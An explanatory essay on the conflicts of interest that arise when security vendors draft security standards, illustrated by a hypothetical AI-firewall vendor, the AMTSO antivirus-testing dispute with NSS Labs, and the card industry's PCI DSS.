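# Security vendors as standard-setters and the conflicts of interest in AI assurance

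## What is the conflict of interest when a security vendor writes a standard?

Organisations use published standards to decide how much protection their computer systems need. A standard is a set of requirements or test rules that its publisher expects others to follow, whether or not the law requires it. Security vendors, the firms that earn money from security products or services, do much of the drafting. Antivirus makers helped to write the rules for testing antivirus software, the payment-card networks wrote the security standard for businesses that handle card data, and AI developers now work with security companies in groups that publish guidance on protecting AI systems. Vendors' involvement is unsurprising, because many of the people who know most about attacks work for them, but it means that a company can help decide what its own customers must buy.

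Checking compliance is also a business. An assessor is a person or firm that checks whether a product or organisation meets a standard, usually for a fee from the party being assessed. Certification is a formal statement that the product or organisation meets the standard. *Conformity assessment*, a page from the international standards body ISO, reserves the word for written assurance from an independent body. ISO does not issue certificates itself. AI assurance is the wider work of checking claims about an AI system's safety or security and reporting the result to the people who rely on the system. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes the British government's definition of it as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems".

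### Conflict and bias

A conflict of interest arises when someone trusted to judge on others' behalf stands to gain from a particular judgement. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter by an American advisory body about doctors and researchers with ties to drug companies, divides the idea into a primary interest, a secondary interest and the risk that the secondary one gets too much weight. For a vendor on a standards committee, the primary interest is that buyers get the protection they need at a price worth paying, and the secondary interest is the vendor's own sales. Wanting sales is legitimate, and a salesman who recommends his own product misleads nobody about his interest in selling it. The problem arises when the vendor also judges what good security requires and readers treat its text as neutral.

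A conflict of interest differs from bias, which is a slant in the finished standard that a reader can look for in the text. A conflict exists whether or not it leads to a slant. A committee of vendors may still write a fair standard, and having nothing to sell does not guarantee a good one. The National Academies treat a conflict as a fact about a person's situation, not a judgment of the person. They also cite research suggesting that even small gifts can influence decisions and that people may not notice the influence, so sincerity is a weak defence.

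Professionals suspected of a conflict of interest often ask critics to judge their decisions rather than their finances. The National Academies reply that many of the people affected cannot judge the decisions, and that those who can may be able to do so only after the harm is done. Many decisions are also close calls with respectable reasons on each side, and whether a standard should require a given defence or only recommend it is very often one of them.

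A vendor can have a conflict of interest without showing any sign of bias. In the SC Media column *Why existing AI security standards fall short*, Elad Schulman, chief executive of the AI security vendor Lasso Security, calls for a universal AI security standard with concrete, auditable controls. Such a standard would probably help Lasso's business, but Schulman identifies himself as its chief executive, recommends no product and asks for an independent certification process. His conflict of interest would matter much more if Lasso drafted the controls.

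### From threat to sale in five steps

Suppose a firm sells only one product, an AI firewall. This software inspects an AI system's inputs and outputs and blocks those it classes as harmful (vendors also call it a guardrail product). The firm joins an industry group that is drafting a standard for AI assistants that read company email.

The conflict of interest first appears in the standard's chapter on the threat. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message so that the AI system reading it obeys them. The vendor's evidence is its own log of blocked messages, which nobody outside the firm can check. The vendor counts every entry as an attack, although some are false alarms and others would have done no harm if they had got through. A high count makes every later requirement in the standard look proportionate.

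A warning of this sort is also hard to disprove. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a system with no known flaw may be secure or may not have failed yet. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not refute the claim that someone will eventually guess it.

Next the firm drafts the requirement. It could oblige companies to install a product that inspects all inputs and outputs, or to ensure that a stranger cannot make the assistant disclose other people's messages by sending an email. A company could satisfy the second wording with an AI firewall, but also by removing the assistant's ability to send anything or by having an employee approve each message. The first wording, which only a product can satisfy, is a product-shaped requirement, meaning that it names or presupposes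 a type of product instead of stating the security result to be reached.

Herley explains why such a clause tends to stay in a standard once it is added. If a defence is sufficient, no system that has it will ever suffer a bad outcome, so a single break-in at a system with the defence disproves the claim. If a defence is necessary, every system without it will eventually suffer a bad outcome. Disproving that would take a system that stays secure forever without the defence, and no one can ever observe that a system will never suffer a bad outcome. So when a committee goes from saying that a defence works to requiring it, no evidence can ever count against the change. New attacks give committees reasons to add defences, but nothing gives them a reason to remove any, so the firm that benefits from the clause has a nearly permanent source of income.

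Third, a vendor that writes the standard also writes the test. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) describes how a seller who knows a finite test can build goods that pass it without having the quality the test is meant to measure. One remedy it proposes is to use cryptography to hide the test from the seller, which doesn't help when the seller wrote the test. Our firm can draw the test attacks from its own log, which contains only what its filter already catches. It can also set the pass mark a little below its own score and leave out any count of legitimate messages a product blocks by mistake.

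If the firm that wrote the standard also runs the certification scheme, it collects fees and decides which rivals pass. If an outside assessor does the work, the firm still picks and pays the assessor. Anderson (2001) describes how that arrangement affected earlier schemes in *Why Information Security is Hard*. Under the Orange Book, the American government's early criteria for secure computers, the government both carried out the evaluations and relied on them. The European scheme that followed, ITSEC, moved the cost to the vendor, and the international Common Criteria kept the change. Vendors then had a reason to look for the evaluator who asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest. The schemes' organisers licensed the evaluators, hoping that the fear of losing a licence would offset this incentive. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and found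 the approach satisfactory in none of them. These are one expert's cases, and disputed cases are not a fair sample, but any vendor that picks and pays its evaluator has the same incentive.

The standard then leads to sales, because a purchasing manager who has to fill in a compliance form needs a certified product and may not care much how well it works. Anderson observes that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers to lower their risk of being fired when something goes wrong, and that corporate lawyers praise this as due diligence. Each sale also gives the vendor more traffic to inspect, and so more blocked messages to report in the next edition of the threat chapter.

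The firm does not have to lie at any point. An honest engineer who believes in the product could defend each choice separately, but the gains add up because the firm makes all the choices.

### Three kinds of vendor

The firewall maker belongs to the most familiar group, the makers of security products. They gain when a standard requires their type of product and when they can pass its test.

An assessor that also sells repairs can earn more when a client fails the assessment. For example, a consultancy might examine a company's AI system, report several weaknesses and offer to fix them. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) studies markets like this, where the expert who diagnoses the problem also sells the treatment. It distinguishes undertreatment, where the customer gets less than the problem needs, from overtreatment, where the customer gets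 more, and from overcharging, where the customer pays for work the expert never did. It cites an American government survey estimating that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary, and a Swiss study which found that the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations. The usual remedy in medicine is to separate doctors from pharmacies, so that the person who prescribes a drug earns nothing from selling it. An assessor that doesn't sell repairs is instead tempted to pass its clients, because a client who fails may hire a different assessor the next year.

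The remaining group is AI developers that also sell security products, such as Google and Microsoft. Both have published frameworks, which Schulman lists among the existing attempts at a standard. Such a developer could gain from a standard that puts most of the duties on the customers who deploy its model, because it would have fewer duties itself and could sell those customers tools to meet theirs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a related conflict inside the leading AI companies, which compete on speed while deciding for themselves whether a system is too risky to release. These companies know more about their systems than any outsider does, but outsiders have good reason to discount what they say.

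### Why buyers cannot judge for themselves

This conflict of interest matters largely because buyers mostly cannot tell which products work. The economics of hidden quality explains why, starting with *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which uses the example of used cars. In Anderson's version, a market holds 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars come to market. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

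The market can disappear when there are many grades of quality. In Akerlof's model, quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A seller values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car should sell. But at any price p up to 2, owners offer only the cars with quality below p. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, which is worth 0.75p to a buyer. Nothing sells because this is always less than the price.

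A car buyer at least learns the car's quality after a few months of driving. Economists classify goods by when buyers learn their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives petrol as an ordinary good whose qualities everyone knows, clothes as a search good that the buyer must inspect first, and wine as an experience good that the buyer can judge only by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, where the expert seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs, and the customer may never find out whether the purchase was right. For example, a motorist whose car runs again after a repair cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment.

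Security is even harder to judge, because a company that installs an AI firewall and detects no breaches for a year does not know whether the product stopped attackers, nobody attacked, or someone got in unnoticed. Anderson and Moore write that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers earn nothing extra for improving it.

Some practitioners think this account overstates what sellers know. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation*, a 2010 post on the blog Financial Cryptography, objects that the lemons model needs a seller who knows the quality, but security sellers know as little as their customers. The post calls the result a market for silver bullets. It cites research by the analysts Forrester, commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA, in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective even though the number and cost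 of incidents varied widely. That finding concerns buyers, so it does not settle what sellers know. If the objection is right, though, a vendor can write a poor standard in good faith, and the claim that vendors know best is weaker.

Akerlof names guarantees, brands and licences as ways that markets cope with hidden quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that honesty can be profitable under certain conditions, one of which is that the customer can either verify the treatment or hold the expert liable if it fails. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model customers who cannot assess the service before or after buying it, and find no equilibrium free of fraud. Security buyers look more like those customers, which is why they turn to standards and certificates. Akerlof also warned that private institutions that step in to repair such a market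 can concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own", and that warning applies directly here.

### The case for vendor authorship

Anyone who wants to exclude vendors from writing standards has to say who would replace them. A vendor with thousands of customers can watch an attack spread from one to the next, while each victim sees a single incident and may prefer not to disclose it. Public information is a poor substitute for the vendor's view. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information about AI companies is often misleading and may not reveal major weaknesses.

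Vendors also know what engineers can build. A committee without engineers might require a filter that stops every injected instruction and never blocks a legitimate message, a rule that everyone would break. The trade association techUK, which leads the industry group in a British consortium on AI assurance, argues in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that industry's "implementation insight" belongs in every strand of the work. As a trade association, techUK has an interest in saying this, but the point is still valid.

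Attackers can change their methods within weeks, but public consultations take far longer. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because the alternative is to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the British technology ministry, reports that private assurance providers have trouble finding talent and keeping pace with AI development. Ministries are unlikely to find this easier, since they offer public-sector pay.

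Standards bodies generally do not pay the people who draft their texts, so employers cover the wages and travel. A vendor can spare an engineer for two years because it expects a return, but a hospital or small charity that will have to follow the standard usually cannot. Rival vendors on a committee each have a reason to strike out a clause that fits only a competitor's product, but they have much less reason to object to one that makes everybody buy the kind of product they all sell.

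Most of these arguments support letting vendors provide evidence and draft standards. They are much weaker grounds for letting vendors cast the deciding vote, design the test or issue certificates, because a vendor can share its incident data without doing any of those. The labour argument is the hardest to answer, because whoever writes the first draft settles much of the wording, and vendors are often the only people offering to write it.

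### What would count as harm

A conflict of interest is a reason to look for harm, but showing harm requires separate evidence. In medicine, the National Academies worry that treatment guidelines may favour their sponsors' products. They find this bias hard to assess because many guideline-writing bodies disclose neither their funding nor their experts' financial ties. For security standards, three kinds of evidence would show that the conflict had caused harm.

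One problem is threat inflation, which means describing a danger as larger, more frequent or more certain than the evidence supports. Alarming claims can be accurate, so the way to check for inflation is to compare vendors' figures with counts from people who don't sell defences.

Requirements modeled on a vendor's product are easier to spot, because the text shows whether a buyer could comply without purchasing that product. Sometimes there is a good technical reason why a buyer could not, and the clause is defensible. It is evidence of harm when other methods would have achieved the same result and the committee excluded them.

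Capture is the hardest to prove. It occurs when an industry steadily steers the body that makes its rules away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. To prove it, critics have to identify a rule that changed, and show that the industry's efforts changed it and that the public was worse off afterwards. A long list of vendors at a regulator's meetings is not enough, since they may have come to supply facts that the regulator lacked.

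## What happened when antivirus makers wrote the rules for testing antivirus?

Antivirus software provides a real case similar to the invented one of the firm that wrote a standard and then its own test. Antivirus makers belong to the organisation that publishes the rules for testing their products, and they outnumber the testers there. In 2018 one of those testers sued the organisation and three vendors, and the US Department of Justice became involved in the dispute.

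### Why antivirus is hard to test

To test antivirus products, a tester collects malicious programs (malware), runs them on computers with different products installed, and counts how many each product stops. Choosing the programs is difficult because there is no complete list of malware from which to draw a random sample. Old files favour products with long blacklists, and files from one country favour products popular there. A large collection may also contain files that are harmless or no longer run, and a product loses marks for rightly ignoring them.

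False alarms matter too, since a product that blocked every file would stop all the malware. Suppose a tester uses 1,000 malicious files and 100,000 harmless ones. Product A blocks 990 of the malicious files and 1,000 of the harmless ones. Product B blocks 970 and 10. A detects 99% of the malware and B detects 97%, but A blocks harmless files a hundred times as often. Deciding how many false alarms should cancel out one missed attack takes judgment, and the makers of A and B will judge it differently.

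Many products also check unfamiliar files against their maker's servers. If the tester disconnects the computer from the internet to stop the malware from spreading, part of the product stops working. If the tester leaves it connected, the maker may see the test files and add them to its blacklist within hours, so the product may do better later the same day. Nobody can repeat the test exactly, because the servers will have changed.

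Testers handled these problems differently, and no outside body certified the testers. SecurityWeek's *Testing Firm NSS Labs Declares War on Antivirus Industry* gives this as the reason the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) was formed in 2008. Its first two documents came out of discussions among more than 40 security experts, testers and journalists, according to eWeek's *Anti-Malware Testing Guidelines Important First Step*. The documents said testers should test openly and check that their samples were malicious. AMTSO's *Documents* lists later papers, including guidance on cloud products (2009), false alarms (2010) and sample selection (2012).

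### How vendors gamed the tests

Testers also complained that some vendors cheated. In 2015 three laboratories, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, jointly announced that the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360 had sent them a version of its product that differed from the one most of its users had. The test version ran a detection engine licensed from the Romanian vendor Bitdefender, with Qihoo's own engine switched off. Most users in China had the opposite settings by default, and the laboratories concluded that this gave them weaker protection and more false alarms. They withdrew Qihoo's awards for that year.

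AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) uses the term "Golden Sample" for a version of a product built to do especially well in a test and not distributed to ordinary users. The standard also covers subtler tricks, such as treating files differently when the product recognises the file names or folders that testers use, or including a feature that switches on only in a test.

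People who had never built or caught such a feature would struggle to write that list. It is a good example of what vendors can bring to a standard, and the accompanying rules restrain the vendors themselves.

### How a test runs under the standard

AMTSO's general principles had not settled the arguments, so its members drafted a formal standard. Suppose a laboratory wants to compare ten products under the 2019 version.

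The laboratory must first give the antivirus vendors at least one notice between two months and five business days before the test starts. AMTSO counts only Monday to Thursday as business days. The laboratory can either write to all the vendors directly, at about the same time, or post the notice on AMTSO's website. A vendor can ask to be left out of the test, but the laboratory can refuse unless its plan lets vendors opt out.

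The notice comes with a test plan that sets out the types of product and threat, the method, the scoring, how the laboratory will find and check its samples, and how vendors can dispute a result. The laboratory should describe the samples well enough for vendors to see why they are relevant, but not in so much detail that a vendor could influence the result.

Each vendor then decides whether to become a "Participant". This is free apart from any fee for entering the test, and it gives the vendor the right to check how the laboratory has configured its product and to comment publicly on the results. In return, the vendor must disclose any feature that it knows prevents accurate testing, any material difference between the tested product and the one customers get, and any material conflict of interest. It signs a statement that it has made these disclosures, and can mark some of them as confidential.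 The laboratory can still test the product of a vendor that declines, but that vendor may comment only on why it declined.

During the test, vendors may not change a product specifically to affect the outcome, but they may send the updates all customers receive. The laboratory must treat every product equally, whoever is paying, and showing the samples to some vendors in advance counts as unfair. If a product's detection rate drops from 90% to zero in a month, the laboratory must try to contact the vendor before calling the product defective.

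The published report must state who funded the test, what other services vendors could have bought from the laboratory, how the laboratory obtained the products, and what conflicts of interest exist. Participants' comments go on AMTSO's website, and the laboratory may reply once to each. AMTSO then reviews the paperwork and, if it is in order, confirms that the test complied.

That confirmation covers only procedure. AMTSO states that the standard does not assure the accuracy of results, so a compliant test can still be wrong. Enforcement is also light. The standard's penalty for a vendor that breaks its duties is loss of Participant status, and AMTSO relies heavily on signed statements to learn whether a vendor has tuned its product for the test.

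Vendors mainly gain advance notice and the right to comment. Testers gain a rule that lets them include a product over its maker's objection, and AMTSO promises to defend complying tests in public. Readers learn who paid for a test. This is fairly even-handed for a standard with so many vendors behind it. The standard lists the fifteen members of its working group to show "the openness and balance of the committee". Ten worked for makers of security products, two for testing laboratories, two for AMTSO itself and one for AppEsteem, a company that certifies software.

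### NSS Labs against the vendors

The worst dispute over these rules began early in 2017, when NSS Labs, a testing company in Austin, Texas, was about to publish a comparison of endpoint protection products, the successors to antivirus that guard individual computers. The comparison gave a bad review to Falcon, made by CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike sued on 10 February, asking for an order to keep its software out of any public test and stop NSS from publishing anything about the company or its technology, according to the US District Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum*. The Register's *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab* (2017) reports that CrowdStrike failed to prevent publication.

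Falcon scored 74.17%, while three newer rivals, Cylance, SentinelOne and Invincea, each scored above 99%. But SecurityWeek reported at the time that NSS had not finished testing Falcon, and that NSS conceded the final rating might have been different if it had.

Vendors could also stop a test less publicly, by forbidding it in the customer's contract. SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs lawsuit takes aim at CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET* describes licence clauses that barred anyone from testing a product without the vendor's permission. Under such clauses, even a tester who buys a copy without the vendor's help risks a lawsuit. NSS alleged that the terms also stopped customers from letting a tester use their copies.

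AMTSO's standard does little about this. It forbids Participants to interfere with a tester's use of "legally obtained" products, but a vendor could argue that a copy bought in breach of its licence was not legally obtained. A vendor that hasn't become a Participant isn't bound by this rule.

On 18 September 2018 NSS filed an antitrust complaint in California against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET, AMTSO and other vendors it did not name. It alleged that the vendors had agreed to use only testers that followed AMTSO's standard, which amounted to a boycott of all other testers. Competition Policy International's *NSS Labs files antitrust suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors* reports a further allegation that the defendants had threatened to stop doing business with testers that voted against the standard.

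A company can usually decline on its own to deal with a tester it distrusts, so the case depended on the alleged agreement. Vikram Phatak, the chief executive of NSS, argued that a vendor will lose sales if it refuses a test alone, but that vendors protect one another from criticism if they refuse together.

NSS also pointed to VirusTotal, a service with a large database of malware that vendors and testers rely on. VirusTotal had suggested restricting access for those who did not sign up to AMTSO. NSS alleged that AMTSO and its vendor members had agreed that only members should have access, and only if their products went to testers who were also members. AMTSO told SecurityWeek that the idea had come from VirusTotal, which feared that the older antivirus companies would leave. Those companies were then in dispute with newer rivals that used machine learning to detect malware, and the threat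 of losing access helped bring those rivals into AMTSO. In either case, a tester outside AMTSO risked losing an important source of samples.

NSS also objected to the advance notice. According to SearchSecurity, it compared the notice to giving vendors the answers before an exam. That comparison goes too far, because a test plan describes the kinds of threat and the source of the samples but doesn't include the samples. Still, a week's warning may be enough to adjust a product, and a surprise test would better show the protection customers ordinarily have. Testing the same products with and without warning would show how much the notice helps vendors.

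### The vendors' reply

The vendors said NSS was a bad tester with a business to protect. CrowdStrike called it a "pay-to-play testing organization" that obtained products through fraud. NSS did not charge vendors for its group tests, but it earned money from paid tests and from selling its reports, so it had its own conflict of interest. A lawsuit that weakened AMTSO's standard would have helped NSS commercially.

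In a more specific complaint, ESET's security evangelist, Tony Anscombe, wrote that the 2017 results had contained numerous errors, and that NSS had agreed at a meeting that April to correct them but had not publicly corrected them all. AMTSO noted that NSS was a member and that an NSS employee had served on the group that wrote the standard. The 2019 text lists an NSS representative among the group's former members.

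Dennis Batchelder, then AMTSO's president, replied that the standard did not tolerate backroom deals or "pay-to-play, undisclosed advantages" for vendors that paid more. But the 2019 text does allow some advantages if they are disclosed. A laboratory may offer previews of results, and the chance to dispute them, only to clients that buy extra consultancy. If it does so and only some vendors take part in the disputes, it should state next to the scores that it excluded some vendors. A careful reader can therefore learn that only some vendors had the chance to dispute their results, but those that paid keep the advantage.

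In May 2019 NSS and CrowdStrike settled all their lawsuits on confidential terms. *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (Dark Reading, 2019) reports that NSS retracted its Falcon results and apologised. A retraction made as part of a settlement is weaker evidence than a neutral expert's finding, because NSS had reasons to end expensive litigation. But this one is consistent with what NSS had conceded in 2017, so the vendors' criticism of the test was probably at least partly right. The retraction is not evidence either way on whether the vendors had agreed on a boycott.

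### The Justice Department and the balance of interests

The case against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET continued. American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, which means a plaintiff must prove that the agreement existed but not that it harmed competition. For most other agreements, a court weighs the benefits against the harm, which usually makes the plaintiff's job much harder. NSS argued that the alleged boycott was illegal *per se*.

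The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 bars courts from applying the *per se* rule to a qualifying standards body while it is developing standards. AMTSO said that it qualified and asked the court to dismiss the *per se* claims.

The US Department of Justice disagreed in its *Statement of Interest of the United States*, filed on 26 June 2019. To qualify, a body's procedures must provide for openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. When Congress passed the law, it explained that balance means no single group of interested people dominates the work. Government guidance from 2016 similarly calls for "no single interest dominating the decision-making".

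The department considered balance especially important because the other safeguards depend on it. A group that controls the votes can easily agree among itself and override everyone else. Openness lets a minority attend and due process lets it speak, but neither will change the result. The department quoted the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Allied Tube*, which warned companies against "stacking the private standard-setting body" with people who share their economic interest. In that case, steel producers had packed an association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code.

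AMTSO had conceded in its own motion to dismiss that "vendors do numerically outnumber testers" among its members. The department took this as an admission that the membership was not balanced, and argued that AMTSO should have to prove that its procedures made up for the imbalance.

The department's own example of a consensus rule is 70% of votes, which can be a weak protection. SecurityWeek put AMTSO's membership at 51 in 2018. Suppose that 40 were vendors and 11 were testers, a split chosen only for illustration, and that everyone votes. Seventy per cent of 51 is 35.7, so a proposal would need 36 votes. The vendors could pass it with four votes to spare even if every tester opposed it. The testers would need the support of five vendors to block a proposal and 25 to pass one.

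Raising the threshold to 80% would help only a little. A proposal would need 41 votes, so the vendors would have to win over only one tester. A rule that also required a majority of the testers (six of the eleven) would protect the testers much better, because the vendors could not get around it by adding members.

Global Security Mag's *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards* reported that the members approved a draft in May 2017, with 35 member organisations present. The cover of AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2018), the first final version, records that the members and the board both approved it on 22 May 2018, but gives no vote count. NSS said in its complaint that the vendors had easily outvoted the testers. MSSP Alert, a trade news site, reported that AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and the Chinese laboratory SKD Labs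 had also objected to the standard.

Vendors all benefit from more notice and more chances to contest a poor score, so it is reasonable to count them as a single interest on those questions, although AMTSO could have answered that they are rivals and do not vote as one.

Counting vendors and testers leaves out the people who buy antivirus, which is the larger gap in the argument. Vendors are often the testers' paying customers, so even a committee split evenly between the two groups could agree on rules that suit them both and give buyers less information.

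The department asked the court only to wait for evidence about how AMTSO made decisions before deciding whether the group qualified for the exemption. It did not say that AMTSO had joined a conspiracy.

### How the case ended

On 13 August 2019 the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted the motions to dismiss. It held that the *per se* claims against AMTSO failed, as the law firm Schwabe explains in *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* (2019), but its *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* allowed NSS to rewrite its complaint.

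NSS filed a new version in October, and the defendants moved to dismiss it in November. NSS dropped the case on 3 December. According to Wilson Sonsini, Symantec's law firm, NSS's response to the new motions was due the next day. The dismissal was without prejudice, so NSS could sue again.

When it announced the dismissal, NSS Labs (2019) gave a more positive explanation, crediting AMTSO with progress towards being "more fair and balanced in its structure" and saying that vendors had become better at working with testers. A company that drops a lawsuit has a strong incentive to describe the outcome as a success, but AMTSO had adopted a revised standard that June, so the rules had changed during the case.

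The claim that the vendors had conspired to boycott NSS never reached trial. The August ruling considered only NSS's allegations and did not test whether it could prove them. NSS never returned to court, and it closed in October 2020, blaming the effects of the pandemic.

### AMTSO in 2026

AMTSO is still a trade body. It says on its website that it has more than 60 members, mainly security vendors and test laboratories. It is a Californian non-profit in the tax class for business associations, and its stated founding purpose is to improve "the business conditions" for making, using, testing and rating security products. Each member organisation has voting rights, and members elect the board from among themselves and vote on major issues, so vendors still gain votes as more of them join.

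The leadership is more evenly divided. AMTSO (2025) announced the election of directors from the laboratories AV-TEST and SecureIQLab and from the vendors OPSWAT and Gen, which owns Norton and Avast. AMTSO (2026) reported that members filled four more seats a year later with Jesse Song of SKD Labs, Alexander Vukcevic of the vendor Avira, former president Dennis Batchelder, and Jamz Yaneza, an individual member who has worked in security at the lender GM Financial.

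That makes three directors from laboratories and three from vendors, though Gen employs two of the three vendor directors because it owns Avira. Yaneza is the closest the board has to a buyer. Stefan Dumitrascu, president since February, founded the testing company Artifact Security and has said he wants to serve "all sides of our membership" (AMTSO, 2026).

Two of the laboratories that had reportedly resisted the standard, AV-TEST and SKD Labs, now have people on AMTSO's board. AMTSO also issued compliance reports on two AV-TEST comparisons in June 2026. The laboratories may have come to see the standard as fair, or they may have had little choice because the vendors whose products they test wanted it.

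The standard has reached version 1.3, which AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) cites as the current text. In September, AMTSO also adopted guidelines for testing products that protect AI agents. Use of the standard is voluntary. A member quoted in an AMTSO leaflet that SE Labs hosts praises its effect on the industry but adds that many tests "are still not run through AMTSO".

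Vendors also still have a good deal of control over which tests the public sees. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos joined a new programme at the British laboratory SE Labs in September. AMTSO confirms compliance only for public tests, and a vendor can often choose a private one. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) gives Virus Bulletin's results for eleven email security products, but omits half of the products it tested that quarter because their makers had opted for private testing.

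## Does payment-card security show that a private standard can work?

Most of AMTSO's members sell or test the products that its standard covers. By contrast, card brands such as Visa and Mastercard, which mainly sell payment services, control the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). This standard sets out how businesses must protect the card data they store, process or transmit. The brands lose business if shoppers stop trusting cards, so they have their own reasons to limit fraud. Security vendors still earn money from the standard, mostly by checking whether businesses comply and by selling them products and advice.

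### Who controls the standard

American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa set up the PCI Security Standards Council in September 2006 to manage an existing standard. The five brands share ownership and governance of the council equally, according to the council's *Founding Members*, although their press release, the council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006), called it independent. The council's general manager described it more accurately as "an industry standards body" in *Prepared testimony of Robert Russo* (2009). *Retail Security Efforts Crippled by Inconsistencies* (Schuman, 2007) quotes a retail executive who called it "nothing but a shell company for Visa".

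The PCI Security Standards Council (2020) later admitted the Chinese network UnionPay as a strategic member, a status the council reserves for multinational card brands (*Strategic Members* page). Founding and strategic members fill the Executive Committee, which sets policy (*Leadership* page), so a company that only sells security products cannot get a seat.

A security vendor can join the card council's Board of Advisors, which votes on new standards and major revisions before the council releases them. The PCI Security Standards Council (2025) listed 64 organisations on the current board. They include the security vendors Palo Alto Networks, RSA, HUMAN Security, Jscrambler and Source Defense, along with banks such as JP Morgan Chase and retailers such as Walmart and Target. At AMTSO, every vendor that joins can vote for the governing board, but adding vendors to the card council's advisory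 board would not change the council's Executive Committee.

Vendors can also try to persuade the council. *The Verizon 2024 Payment Security Report* (van Oosten and Ward, 2024), a presentation at a council meeting, described the outside code that runs on modern shopping websites as "Unmonitored, Unmanaged, Unprotected". Ciske van Oosten works for Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard. Stephen Ward was the marketing chief of Source Defense, which sells protection against such code, and now sits on the Board of Advisors. The council's meetings had 43 sponsors in 2025, 59% more than the year before, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Such access may well affect the standard's text, and some clauses do name types of product. But the vendors have to convince card brands that do not profit from selling those products.

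### How the standard binds a shop

No American federal law requires businesses to follow PCI DSS, though Nevada, Minnesota and Washington refer to it in state law. Contracts make it binding. A merchant that wants to take cards needs an account with an acquiring bank, which collects the payments for it, and the bank needs membership of the card networks. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, explain that the merchant must report its compliance to the bank to keep its account, and the bank must report its own compliance to the networks to keep its membership. The PCI council writes the rules but leaves enforcement to the networks, as American Banker's *New PCI Standard Council to Add Clarity Industry Input* reported when the council began. The networks can fine a merchant or stop it from taking their cards.

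An online shop that handles 200,000 card transactions a year fills in a questionnaire about its own security and hires an approved scanning vendor, a company that probes its website from outside every quarter for known weaknesses. The shop sends the results to its bank, and nobody visits. If the shop grows past six million transactions a year, it must also pay a Qualified Security Assessor, an outside firm that inspects its systems on site and interviews its staff. Between one million and six million, whether it needs a visit depends on the card network.

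Most merchants are small, so the system relies heavily on the questionnaire. Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could check the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the longest version for merchants. Another 271 concern company policies and the capabilities of the merchant's software, which no outsider can verify automatically. They found no direct legal penalty for a false answer. The main risk is a fine if thieves steal card data and an investigation finds that the merchant had not complied.

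Fines are only part of what a breach can cost a merchant. The bank that issued a stolen card usually refunds the customer and replaces the card. Network rules can let that bank recover some of its losses from the merchant's bank, which can pass the cost on to the merchant under their contract. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, argued in 2007 that the potential fines were tiny compared with the full cost of exposing card data. A merchant therefore has reason to protect the data even if it expects to pass every assessment.

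### Who pays for better security?

The card brands have an interest in limiting fraud, but that doesn't settle who should pay to limit it. In March 2009 a US House subcommittee held a hearing on the standard, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010). Its chair, Yvette Clarke, said compliance could cost the largest merchants up to $18 million a year. Bennie Thompson, who chaired the full committee, was troubled by testimony suggesting that card companies cared more about "reallocating their fraud costs" than about improving their products.

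Retailers wanted a different solution. David Hogan of the National Retail Federation told the hearing that the card companies should stop requiring merchants to store card data. In Retail IT Insights' *NRF Calls PCI Standards 'Elaborate Patch'*, he argues that it makes more sense to keep the data in a few secure places than to expect millions of merchants to protect it. Hogan had an interest too, since the plan would save his members money, but his argument is still strong because a thief cannot steal card numbers from a shop that does not keep them.

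Clarke made a similar argument about chip cards. As Britain moved from magnetic stripes to chips, losses on transactions there fell from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. But counterfeit fraud against British customers rose by 46% between 2006 and 2007, because criminals used counterfeit cards in countries that had not adopted chips. The chips therefore seem to have worked where shops used them, but some of the crime moved elsewhere.

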